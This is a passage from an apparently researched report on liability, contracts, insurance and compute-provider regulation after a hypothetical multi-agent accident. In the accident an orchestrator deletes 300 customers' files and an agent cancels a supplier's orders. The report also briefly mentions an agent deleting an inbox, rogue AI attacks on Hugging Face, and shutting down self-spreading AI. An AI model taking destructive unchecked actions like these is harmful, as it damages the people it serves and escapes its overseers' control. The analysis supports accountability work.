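|---|---|---|
| Milan company (deployer) | Yes, for breach of contract | Yes, for breach of contract |
| Irish firm (system provider) | Yes, for a defective product and for fault | Yes, for fault |
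| Singapore firm (system provider) | Yes, for a defective component and for fault | Yes, for fault |
| US model developer | No | No |
| Chinese model developer | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Malaysian compute provider | No | No |
| Indian tooling provider | No | No |

The customers' best claim is against the Milan company, which promised to store their files. Under Article 1228 of the Italian Civil Code, a company that uses others to perform a contract is liable for their deliberate or careless acts, so the Milan company can't make its customers work out whether the Irish firm or the one in Singapore was at fault. The customers also have a good claim against the Irish firm, because its orchestrator deleted files without a check.

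The supplier relies on the UN convention on international sales against the Milan company, which cancelled orders it was bound to honour. The convention doesn't require fault. It excuses a breach caused by an obstacle beyond a company's control, but the Milan company chose the agent and gave it power over the orders. Against the Irish and Singapore firms, the supplier has to rely on Brazilian tort law. Brazil's Civil Code allows compensation for lost profits caused by fault and has no general bar on purely financial loss, so the supplier does better under its own law than it would in England or California.

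The claims against most of the other firms fail on the evidence in the log. The US developer's model passed on the instruction correctly, and it was the Irish firm that let the orchestrator act on an unchecked list. The Indian tool returned correct data, and the Malaysian computers worked. The Chinese model may have contributed to the misreading, but the Singapore firm chose that model, wrote its instructions and could have tested it on repeat orders. To hold the Chinese model's developer liable, the victims would have to show that the model was less safe than people may expect of a general-purpose model, and they have no evidence of that.

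The court finds the Milan, Irish and Singapore firms liable to both groups of victims.

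## Dividing the loss between the firms

Three firms are now liable for the same loss, and the court has to decide each one's share. Suppose it puts 50 per cent of the fault on the Singapore firm, whose agent misread the list, 30 per cent on the Irish firm, whose orchestrator didn't check it, and 20 per cent on the Milan company, which let the agent cancel orders without asking anyone. Their shares of the Brazilian supplier's €2.4 million loss are then €1.2 million, €720,000 and €480,000. Suppose also that the Singapore firm can't pay. (The sums below ignore the €40,000 that the Irish firm owes it.) Legal systems differ on who bears the missing €1.2 million.

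### Who bears an unpaid share

Under several-only liability, each firm owes only its own share. The supplier collects €720,000 from the Irish firm and €480,000 from the Milan company, a total of €1.2 million. The supplier bears the other half of the loss, although it did nothing wrong.

Under joint and several liability, the supplier can take the whole €2.4 million from any one firm. If it chooses the Irish firm, that firm can claim contribution from the other two, but it gets €480,000 from the Milan company and nothing from Singapore. It therefore bears €1.92 million, or 80 per cent of the loss, although it was only 30 per cent at fault. If the supplier had chosen the Milan company, the Irish firm would have paid only its own €720,000 share. The supplier has no reason to care which firm bears the loss, so the result may depend on which is easier to sue.

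Under reallocation, the solvent firms share the missing €1.2 million. If they split it in proportion to their fault, 30 to 20, the Irish firm bears 60 per cent of the whole loss and the Milan company 40 per cent.

| Rule | Supplier recovers | Irish firm bears | Milan company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | €1.2 million | €720,000 | €480,000 |
| Joint and several, Irish firm pays first | €2.4 million | €1.92 million | €480,000 |
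| Joint and several, Milan company pays first | €2.4 million | €720,000 | €1.68 million |
| Proportional reallocation | €2.4 million | €1.44 million | €960,000 |

These sums are based on tort liability for all three firms. The Milan company also broke its contracts of sale, so the supplier could claim the full amount from it even in a country with several-only liability. The choice of rule matters most to victims who have no contract with any firm in the pipeline.

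Many American states compromise between these rules. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common compromise, under which a defendant can owe the whole loss only if it has at least 51 per cent of the fault. No firm in the Milan case reaches 51 per cent, so the supplier would recover €1.2 million. With a threshold of 50 per cent, only the Singapore firm could owe the whole loss, and it has no money. Pipelines spread fault over several firms, so thresholds like these will often leave the victim no better off than several-only liability.

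The percentages are also much less reliable than the sums make them look. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in two of four accidents involving generative AI, one of them a loss of data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the firm that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself, and 36 per cent gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the measure, they moved some of that blame to the victim or the user.

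Participants worked alone and online, without deliberating as a real jury would, and the range is very wide. Still, the study gives some reason to prefer joint and several liability, because under that rule shifting blame among defendants doesn't reduce what the victim can collect, although shifting it to the victim still does. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They report that Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides liability for discrimination claims between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

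*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes basing each firm's share on how far its intentions shaped the harmful output at its own stage of the pipeline. A firm that stripped out a model's safety limits would take on some of the developer's share. This is sensible for deliberate changes but helps less in the Milan case, where neither firm meant to cause harm.

Italy and Brazil both have joint and several liability, and both divide an insolvent firm's share among the other liable firms. Italy divides it in proportion to their own shares, while Brazil's Civil Code divides it equally. The Brazilian rule would leave the Irish firm with €1.32 million of the supplier's loss and the Milan company with €1.08 million. Under Rome II, the law that made the paying firm liable to the victim also governs its claim against the others, so Brazilian law would probably apply to the supplier's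 loss and Italian law to the customers'.

In the Milan case, the Irish firm pays both groups of victims in full. The two firms then agree to apply the Italian rule to both losses, which avoids paying experts to argue about two legal systems. The Irish firm bears €1.44 million of the supplier's loss and €360,000 of the customers', and the Milan company bears the remaining €960,000 and €240,000.

### How contracts change the division

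The two firms could settle on those terms because, in this example, their contract doesn't limit what either can claim from the other. Most standard contracts for AI services do, including Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *OpenAI Business Terms* that a newer OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 and keeps the liability cap and binding arbitration.

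| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on either side's liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, the customer's payments |
| Provider's indemnity to the customer | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity to the provider | Claims over the customer's inputs and data, or prohibited uses | Claims over the customer's applications and content, or prohibited uses |
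| Governing law for customers in the EU | Irish | Irish |
| Forum for those customers | Arbitration in Dublin | Arbitration, remotely or in San Francisco unless the parties agree on another place |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. The providers give one for claims that their services infringe intellectual property, but not for damage an agent does when it deletes files or cancels orders. OpenAI's customers give it a much broader indemnity. If the Brazilian supplier sued OpenAI over an agent that an Irish firm had built on OpenAI's model, the Irish firm would have to defend OpenAI and pay any damages, with no cap.

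Anthropic's terms also exclude claims for lost profits, revenue and data, whatever the amount. Those are the main losses in the Milan case. The section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, makes customers responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf, for suitable oversight and for any purchases. Customers use other companies' apps at their own risk.

These are standard terms, and a large customer may negotiate better ones. But the main limit is common across the industry. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also generally capped liability at about a year's fees in their standard cloud agreements.

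#### The effect of a €60,000 cap

A company that pays €5,000 a month for its agent would have a cap of €60,000. Suppose the Irish firm's contract with the Milan company had contained such a cap, and the supplier had collected the whole €2.4 million from the Milan company. Without the cap, the Milan company could recover €720,000 from the Irish firm, or €1.44 million with proportional reallocation. With the cap, it would recover €60,000 and bear the remaining €2.34 million, or 97.5 per cent of the loss, despite being only 20 per cent at fault.

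Caps like Anthropic's and OpenAI's limit both parties' liability. If the supplier had collected from the Irish firm instead, the same cap could have stopped that firm from recovering more than €60,000 from the Milan company. The Irish firm would then bear almost the entire loss just because the supplier chose to collect from it.

A cap may not apply to contribution. The claim arises because both firms owed money to the same victim, whether or not they had a contract with each other. The firm bringing it seeks a fair share of a common debt rather than damages for a bad service. But firms can limit contribution if they clearly agree to do so. England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, for example, preserves express terms that regulate or exclude it.

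Whether a liability cap covers contribution claims depends a good deal on its wording. Anthropic's cap covers damages "arising out of or related to" its terms, including in tort, and a court or arbitrator could easily read that to include contribution. OpenAI's covers total liability "under the Agreement", which leaves more room to argue that contribution falls outside it. Italian law can also defeat a cap, because a firm can't limit its liability for gross negligence in advance, and a cap in standard terms normally needs the customer's specific written approval. A contract under Irish law might avoid both rules.

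The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly allows one such agreement. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can waive its right to recover from that firm. This encourages manufacturers to work with start-ups, but the manufacturer then bears the cost of the start-up's mistakes.

Arbitration can cause further trouble, because the Milan court can't normally decide a dispute that the Irish firm and a model developer have agreed to send to an arbitrator. The arbitrator hears the case separately, often in private, and may reach a different view of who was at fault, so the Irish firm could lose both cases.

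#### Why victims can ignore the cap

The Brazilian supplier never accepted the Irish firm's liability cap, so it can claim its full loss from that firm. But it can't rely on the promises in the contract that sets the cap, and OpenAI's agreement expressly denies rights to third parties.

The Product Liability Directive gives the 300 customers extra protection, because it doesn't let a manufacturer limit its liability to an injured person by contract. The customers did agree to their contracts with the Milan company, so those terms may bind them. IMDA's working group worried that each firm in the chain would use disclaimers to pass the risk on until the end user bore all of it. Singapore and other countries have laws against unfair terms that prevent some of this.

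### What insurers cover and exclude

A small firm can pay a large judgment if it has the right insurance. To cover AI agents, it increasingly needs a specialist policy, because general insurers are adding exclusions for AI.

Many American insurers base their policies on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for products and completed work, removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI to include any machine-learning system that can create text or code, which includes practically every agent that runs on a language model. A broader form also removes cover for personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, according to Big I's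 *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

Insurers don't have to use these forms, but a lawyer who handles coverage disputes told Insurance Journal that more insurers were applying to state regulators to use them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

The exclusions would make little difference in the Milan case. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damage to physical property, and ISO's standard policy already excludes electronic data from its definition of tangible property. Cancelled orders aren't property damage either. Technology errors and omissions insurance would be more useful, because it covers financial loss that a firm's faulty service causes to others. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks cyber and property policies may also cover some business interruption caused by AI.

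Some insurers now cover agents explicitly. In January 2026 Armilla AI raised the limit of its AI liability policy to $25 million per organisation and said it had improved the cover for autonomous agents (Armilla AI, 2026). That limit would be more than enough for the Milan losses. Armilla writes policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, and *Armilla AI*, published by Lloyd's, lists invented answers and algorithmic errors among the risks covered. Both sources are summaries, so a firm would have to read the policy itself to find out whether it covers mistakes by another company's agent.

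An accident with an agent can also go uncovered if the cyber insurer blames the software and the technology insurer blames the AI. Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* describes a package in which the two insurers agree in advance how to divide a mixed loss. The firms in a pipeline could make a similar agreement.

This insurance is hard to price. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, identifies thin records and unpredictable behaviour as the central problems for insurers. Li gives the example of OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was difficult to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. If an insurer can't tell a careful firm from a careless one, it has to charge them similar premiums, and the careful firm gets little reward.

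### Whether the cost falls on firms that can prevent the harm

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), the economist Steven Shavell judged liability rules by their effect on the total cost of accidents. That cost is what firms spend on precautions plus the losses they should expect anyway:

x + p(x)L

If x is spending on precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident after that spending, and L is the loss, a firm that bears the whole loss has a reason to minimise x + p(x)L. A firm that bears only a share s of the loss minimises x + s·p(x)L instead, so it may skip a precaution whose total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost.

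Suppose the Irish firm could add a check to its orchestrator for €25,000 a year, and this would cut the yearly chance of a €2.4 million accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. The check would save €72,000 a year in expected losses, so it is worth adding. Whether the Irish firm would pay for the check depends on how much of the loss it expects to bear.

| Rule | Irish firm's loss per accident | Its yearly saving from the check | Worth €25,000 to the firm? |
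|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | €720,000 | €21,600 | No |
| Joint and several, Irish firm pays first | €1.92 million | €57,600 | Yes |
| Proportional reallocation | €1.44 million | €43,200 | Yes |
| Milan company pays first, €60,000 cap applies | €60,000 | €1,800 | No |

The figures are invented, and they assume that the Irish firm pays its share of any accident even if it has installed the check. Under a negligence rule, installing the check might free the firm from liability altogether. The firm would then save 4 per cent of €720,000, or €28,800, and the check would be worth buying even under several-only liability. With the cap, the check would still be a bad investment. Several-only liability gives the firm this incentive only if the court notices when the check is missing.

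No rule in the table gives the Singapore firm a reason to be careful, because it can't pay, whatever the court decides. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Joint and several liability and reallocation deal with it indirectly. If the Irish firm has to bear the Singapore firm's share, it has a reason to avoid careless or uninsured suppliers. This is probably the best economic argument for those rules in a pipeline, but it holds only if the Irish firm can control which suppliers its orchestrator chooses.

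There is also a reasonable argument for caps. A provider that charges €60,000 a year can't know whether a customer's agent is sorting photographs or ordering millions of euros' worth of goods. The customer knows how much it could lose, and it can keep backups, limit the agent's permissions and buy insurance. But it may not know what could go wrong. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that suppliers often don't share what they know about risks, and that some risks appear only when several firms' technologies interact. A cap that leaves the customer with nearly the whole loss therefore makes sense when a backup would have prevented the loss, but much less sense when the cause was a missing check that the customer couldn't see.

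*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests registering which firm controls each layer of an AI system and holding that firm liable if the layer fails. This follows the same economic logic, since the firm that controls a layer can usually prevent the harm. Where two layers fail, as in the Milan case, a court would still have to divide the loss between the firms that control them.

### Terms to agree before an agent starts work

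The Irish firm could have avoided most of its extra cost by limiting which suppliers its orchestrator could use. Its contract with the Milan company could have required that company to hand tasks only to firms on an approved list, or to ask before using a new firm for anything that deletes data or commits money. A shorter list means fewer specialist agents to choose from and probably higher prices. The restriction may not be worthwhile for low-risk work, such as searching public websites.

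Each firm on the list should accept the same duties about records and pass them on to its own suppliers. Useful terms would require it to:

- log every handoff under a shared task number and keep the log for at least 180 days;
- stop deletion within a day of hearing about an accident;
- give the relevant entries to the other firms without waiting for a court order.

With these terms, the Milan company wouldn't have needed an urgent order from a Singapore judge to save the log. It would still want the right to enforce the terms directly, because its contract is only with the Irish firm.

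Suppliers should also prove that they have insurance. Whatever the limit, the buyer needs to know that the policy covers financial loss to third parties, applies to claims brought in Europe and has no exclusion for generative AI. Fortune (2025) reported on a start-up, AIUC, that audits agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance priced according to the results. An orchestrator could check for a certificate of such insurance before handing over a task, as long as the insurer offered a reliable way to confirm that the policy was still in force.

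The contract should state whether its cap applies to contribution. A fair compromise would keep the low cap for ordinary complaints about the service and set a much higher one, matched to the insurance, for money that either firm owes to third parties. The firms could also agree that one of them will compensate victims first and that they will divide the loss later. IMDA's group considered a similar arrangement under strict liability, with the first payer chosen for its financial strength or its closeness to the harm. The group expected disputes over technical evidence to slow the later division.

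The group gave the example of a company whose staff review its agent's purchase orders once a week, and which reserves the right to cancel any order within that week. In the Milan case, a useful right would instead let the company withdraw a mistaken cancellation before the supplier resold the goods.

A small deployer can't expect a large model developer to rewrite its standard terms. It has a better chance with the system provider, which wants its business and controls the orchestrator. The system provider can refuse to deal with specialist agents whose owners won't accept the terms. If an orchestrator finds a new supplier mid-task, nobody has time to negotiate, so the supplier must have accepted the terms beforehand, for example by joining a marketplace that requires them.

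## Using control over computing power to trace and stop agents

Contracts impose duties only on firms that accept them, and a careless or dishonest firm may refuse. But every agent needs computers, and many firms rent theirs. Governments could regulate the compute providers that own the machines, or the trade in the chips inside them. In the Milan case, regulating compute providers would involve the Malaysian host, which nobody has had to contact so far.

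### The case for regulating compute providers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to check who their biggest customers are, much as banks do. The scheme would apply above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers.

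*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. A government can keep chips from a particular buyer, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can also count chips and the operations they perform.

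A month later, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compared compute providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. In their scheme, providers would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off any customer that breaks the rules. Two of their examples resemble the problem of a runaway agent. A provider's records could help investigators trace an incident to a real person or company, and the provider could disable an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

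All three papers were mainly about the most capable models, though, and their argument is strongest for training. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold, would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 100 days. No provider could overlook a customer that large. An agent's task uses far less computing power, and the firm running it may be one of thousands of small customers.

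Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider also excludes services that offer ready-made models. The US developer in the Milan case would therefore not count as a compute provider when it serves its model to the Irish firm, but the company that rents machines to the developer would.

### Four proposals and where they stand

#### Identity checks for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers. Providers would have to collect and verify each foreign customer's name, address, payment and contact details, record the internet addresses it used, and find out who ultimately owned the account. They would have to keep this information for two years after the account closed and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The rule would also let the department restrict the accounts of foreign customers involved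 in malicious hacking.

The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump signed one in January 2021, and President Biden signed the other, Order 14110, in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place. This preserved the legal basis for the identity checks but removed the main legal basis for a linked duty to report foreign customers' large training runs. By the end of 2025 the department had not issued a final rule.

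Two members of Congress introduced a more recent bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that doesn't know what its customers are running will have little to report.

#### Reports of large training runs

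Order 14110 also made developers report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second (roughly 100,000 H100 chips) had to report the cluster too. Both duties ended when Trump revoked the order.

California's SB 53 now uses the same 10²⁶ threshold for models. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review, and a state agency must review the definitions every year. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

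The law also sets a high bar for harm. It focuses on catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The losses in the Milan case are a few hundred times smaller than that. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that even the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law, although the developer was one of the largest in the world.

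The EU uses a lower threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission. The Commission therefore learns who developed a powerful model, but not who is running it or for what purpose.

#### Licences for remote access

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can often rent the same chips over the internet. The Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let the department require a licence for remote access to controlled chips and punish firms that provide access without one.

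The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Latham & Watkins explain that it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that it was still moving through Congress at the end of July. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief that supports the bill, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If Congress passes the bill, the department will still have to decide which customers and chips need a licence.

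#### Location checks for chips

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported AI chips are somewhere they shouldn't be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes smuggling as extensive enough to undermine American export controls. The checks under the bill could include inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

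In a typical design for the signals, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The time this takes puts an upper limit on the distance between them:

d ≤ vt/2

Here d is the distance, t is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and v is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip look further away than it is but never closer, so a smuggler would have to extract the key to fake a nearby location.

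Locating a chip by how quickly it replies to a server is precise enough to catch smuggling to China but not to settle jurisdiction. A reply that reached a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could rule out mainland China, but it wouldn't show whether the chip was in Singapore or just across the strait in Malaysia.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the checks "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him in private that they could do them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this.

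Supporters want Congress to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July article on the website of Senator Banks's office, the Senate's version was expected to include it, but negotiations were still going on in November. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected a final text in December.

The details could weaken it considerably. A House committee's version from March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the checks and lets it choose the method. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, points out that this version allows "periodic" audits and doesn't require surprise visits, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence. Her objection seems fair. The House Rules Committee (2026) has also published an amendment by Representative Bill Huizenga that would begin with a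 study of possible methods and a report to Congress.

### How much computing one task uses

Running a model takes about two operations for each active parameter and each token it processes. (Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and engineers call these the active ones.) An estimate for one task is therefore:

C ≈ 2 × N × T

N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish N. In a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters. DeepSeek's R1, which has 37 billion, is a reasonable stand-in for the specialist agent in Singapore. Suppose each agent processes 10 million tokens, which is generous for sorting a list of orders and files. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical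 incident with as many agents as shared the message board in the Hugging Face case.

| Work | Operations | Share of a 10²⁵ threshold | Share of a 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist agent, 37 billion active parameters | 7.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 135 million |
| Main agent, 450 billion active parameters | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 11 million |
| 1,200 agents like the main one | 1.1 × 10²² | 1 in 930 | 1 in 9,300 |

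These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because the parameter count is a guess and long documents need extra calculations. But even if the main agent used a hundred times more computing than estimated, it would stay below a hundred-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The laws also count only the operations used to train a model, so no amount of ordinary use would trigger them.

At the speed assumed earlier, the specialist agent's work amounts to about half an hour on one H100 chip. It would probably take longer in practice, because chips tend to work less efficiently when generating text. Renting an H100 cost a few dollars an hour at the end of 2025, so the task that destroyed €3 million of value might have added a dollar or two to the Singapore firm's bill. The host probably wouldn't see even that, because a machine serving many requests at once looks busy all day.

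Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because a threshold low enough to catch the specialist agent's task would also catch almost every business that uses AI. Heim and colleagues defended their scheme on privacy grounds partly by arguing that it would leave such customers alone. Identity checks on every account make more sense for agents, since they don't depend on measuring anything.

### Capable models below the training thresholds

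Thresholds based on training compute also miss many of the models that agents run on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. The thread by backslashN adds that the figure includes the later stages of training too.

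David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations because it could burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 100 times as much, or 10²⁷. This figure is compatible with Kaplan's statement if a few of the largest models use far more than the rest. But Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, which is a reason for some caution about the 10²⁷ figure.

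Even the lower threshold would miss an important open-weight model. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and token. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is a third of 10²⁵ and a thirtieth of 10²⁶. Turning V3 into R1 took little extra training by comparison. Newer Chinese models may have used more computing power, but a firm building a specialist agent doesn't need the newest one.

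In the same forum thread, backslashN worries that smaller data centres may soon be enough to train dangerous models, which would weaken international agreements that rely on monitoring large ones. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need. The answer matters a great deal for catastrophic risks but much less for accidents like the one in Milan. There, the specialist agent did damage because the orchestrator acted on its list without checking it, and a much weaker model could have made the same mistake.

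### Resellers, small hosts and private machines

Identity checks avoid the problem of thresholds, but they identify only the provider's direct customer. If an American cloud company rents machines to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which rents them to the Singapore firm, the cloud company has records only of the reseller. To address this, the 2024 proposal would have extended the checks to foreign resellers. The cloud company would still have depended on how carefully each reseller checked its own customers.

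Small hosts are another weak point. Regulators can realistically supervise the three companies that dominate the cloud market, but the rest is spread over many others. On some online marketplaces, people rent out chips they keep at home. A small host may have nobody on duty at night to read an urgent request, and a dishonest customer can choose the host that asks the fewest questions.

A firm can also do without a host. R1's parameters take up about 700 gigabytes, so a single server with eight recent chips can run the full model. If the Singapore firm kept such a server in its office, no compute provider would have any record of its work or any way to stop it. The seller of the server might know who bought it but couldn't switch it off.

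Where there is a computing provider, it can see only part of what happens. Heim and colleagues think that providers can probably use billing data and basic technical measurements to tell training from ordinary use and to count the operations. They concede that a provider can't see finer details, such as which data a customer trained a model on, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Nor can it distinguish an instruction to delete 300 people's files from any other outgoing encrypted message.

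Their suggested answer is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted from the host even while processing it. A customer could use this to prove selected facts about its work without revealing the rest, which might help a regulator verify that a firm had run a required safety test. But it could hinder an accident investigator, because a host that can't read its customer's memory can preserve only an encrypted copy, which is useless without the customer's keys.

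### Dependence on American chips and clouds

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and run its three largest cloud services. American rules can therefore influence data centres in countries that have no AI rules of their own. Few other governments could do anything similar, and a treaty might take a decade.

Supporters of location checks argue that the checks would also help other countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says that without them the United States must either restrict exports broadly and drive buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept smuggling. It argues that the checks could allow the country to sell more chips safely.

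But the controls serve American foreign policy first. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) states that American technology should be the foundation of the global AI ecosystem to advance the foreign policy and national security objectives of the United States and its allies and partners. A government that disagrees with Washington can read that as a warning, particularly after the sanctions on the International Criminal Court. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also raises a security objection, arguing that location features would give attackers a new way into the chips, including those in allied countries.

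China reacted before the Chip Security Act had become law. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and referred to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. That November, Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Beijing had wanted to promote its own chipmakers for years, so the tracking proposals were probably more a justification than the cause.

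Malaysia, by contrast, began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips in July 2025, under American pressure over smuggling. It had good reason to cooperate because its growing data centre industry relies on those chips. The permits give Malaysian regulators better records of where chips go, but not of who rents them.

The EU and India are paying for their own computing capacity. This makes them less dependent on American cloud companies, but they still depend on American export policy as long as they fill the new data centres with Nvidia chips. In 2024, Heim and colleagues had already warned that oversight through compute providers could make it harder for American companies to sell abroad, especially to governments, and that AI work might move to countries with weaker rules unless many states adopted the scheme together.

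Both sides have a point, but they are partly discussing different uses of the same power. A narrow duty to identify customers and keep records would give foreign buyers little reason to leave, while the threat of a politically motivated cut-off gives them a strong reason. American rules can no longer reach hosts that switch to other suppliers. If the United States wants these controls to work against harmful agents in ten years, it would be wise to use them sparingly in other disputes.

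### What the proposals would do in the Milan case

None of the four proposals is aimed at accidents, so they work poorly when applied to one. The table assumes that each was already law when the Milan company's agent started work.

| Proposal | Would it identify the Singapore firm? | Would it preserve records? | Would it allow a shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks (the 2024 US proposal) | Only if the Malaysian host resells an American cloud | Customer details for two years, but not the agent's log | Only for malicious hacking |
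| Reports of large training runs | No | Records about the model's development, not the task | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Only if its access needs an American licence | Possibly licence records, but not the agent's log | Through the licence, on national security or foreign policy grounds |
| Chip Security Act | No, it would locate the chip but not the person renting it | Only records of where the chip was | No |

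None of this would have changed the outcome for the Milan company, which already had the Singapore firm's name from the Irish firm and the Singapore firm's log from a Singapore court. The outcome would have been different if the specialist agent had belonged to someone who registered under a false name and then disappeared. The Irish firm would then have had little more than the internet address that received the task. Public registers show which host an address belongs to, and the host may be the only one with a record of who paid for the machine using it.

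For that situation, a more useful law would require hosts to verify every business customer's identity, record which customer used each internet address and when, and answer emergency requests at any hour by freezing a machine and keeping a copy of its contents. None of these duties requires the host to know what the agent was doing or how much computing it used. Malaysia could impose them on its own hosts without waiting for the United States.

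The emergency duty needs a safeguard against false complaints, because a company could otherwise shut down a rival's service with one phone call. Nayara had to go to court before Microsoft restored its services, and a small company might go out of business while it waited for a hearing. A freeze could lapse after 48 hours unless a judge extends it, and anyone who requests one in bad faith could have to pay for the damage. The host would keep the copy for longer, since that barely affects the customer.

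## Proposed liability rules, treaties and compensation funds

A host's records may identify the firm behind a harmful agent, but that doesn't ensure the firm will pay. In the Milan case, the Singapore firm owed half of the €3 million, but the Irish and Milan companies ended up bearing that share. Lawmakers and academics have proposed rules that would create new duties to pay, make claims easier to prove, or help victims recover money held in another country. Most proposals would do only one of these things.

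### Compulsory records and a presumption against the orchestrator

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity that ties each agent to its developer. She also wants lawmakers to tell courts how to allocate liability when no human chose the combination of agents. Her three options are joint and several liability, shares based on fault, and a presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless it can prove otherwise.

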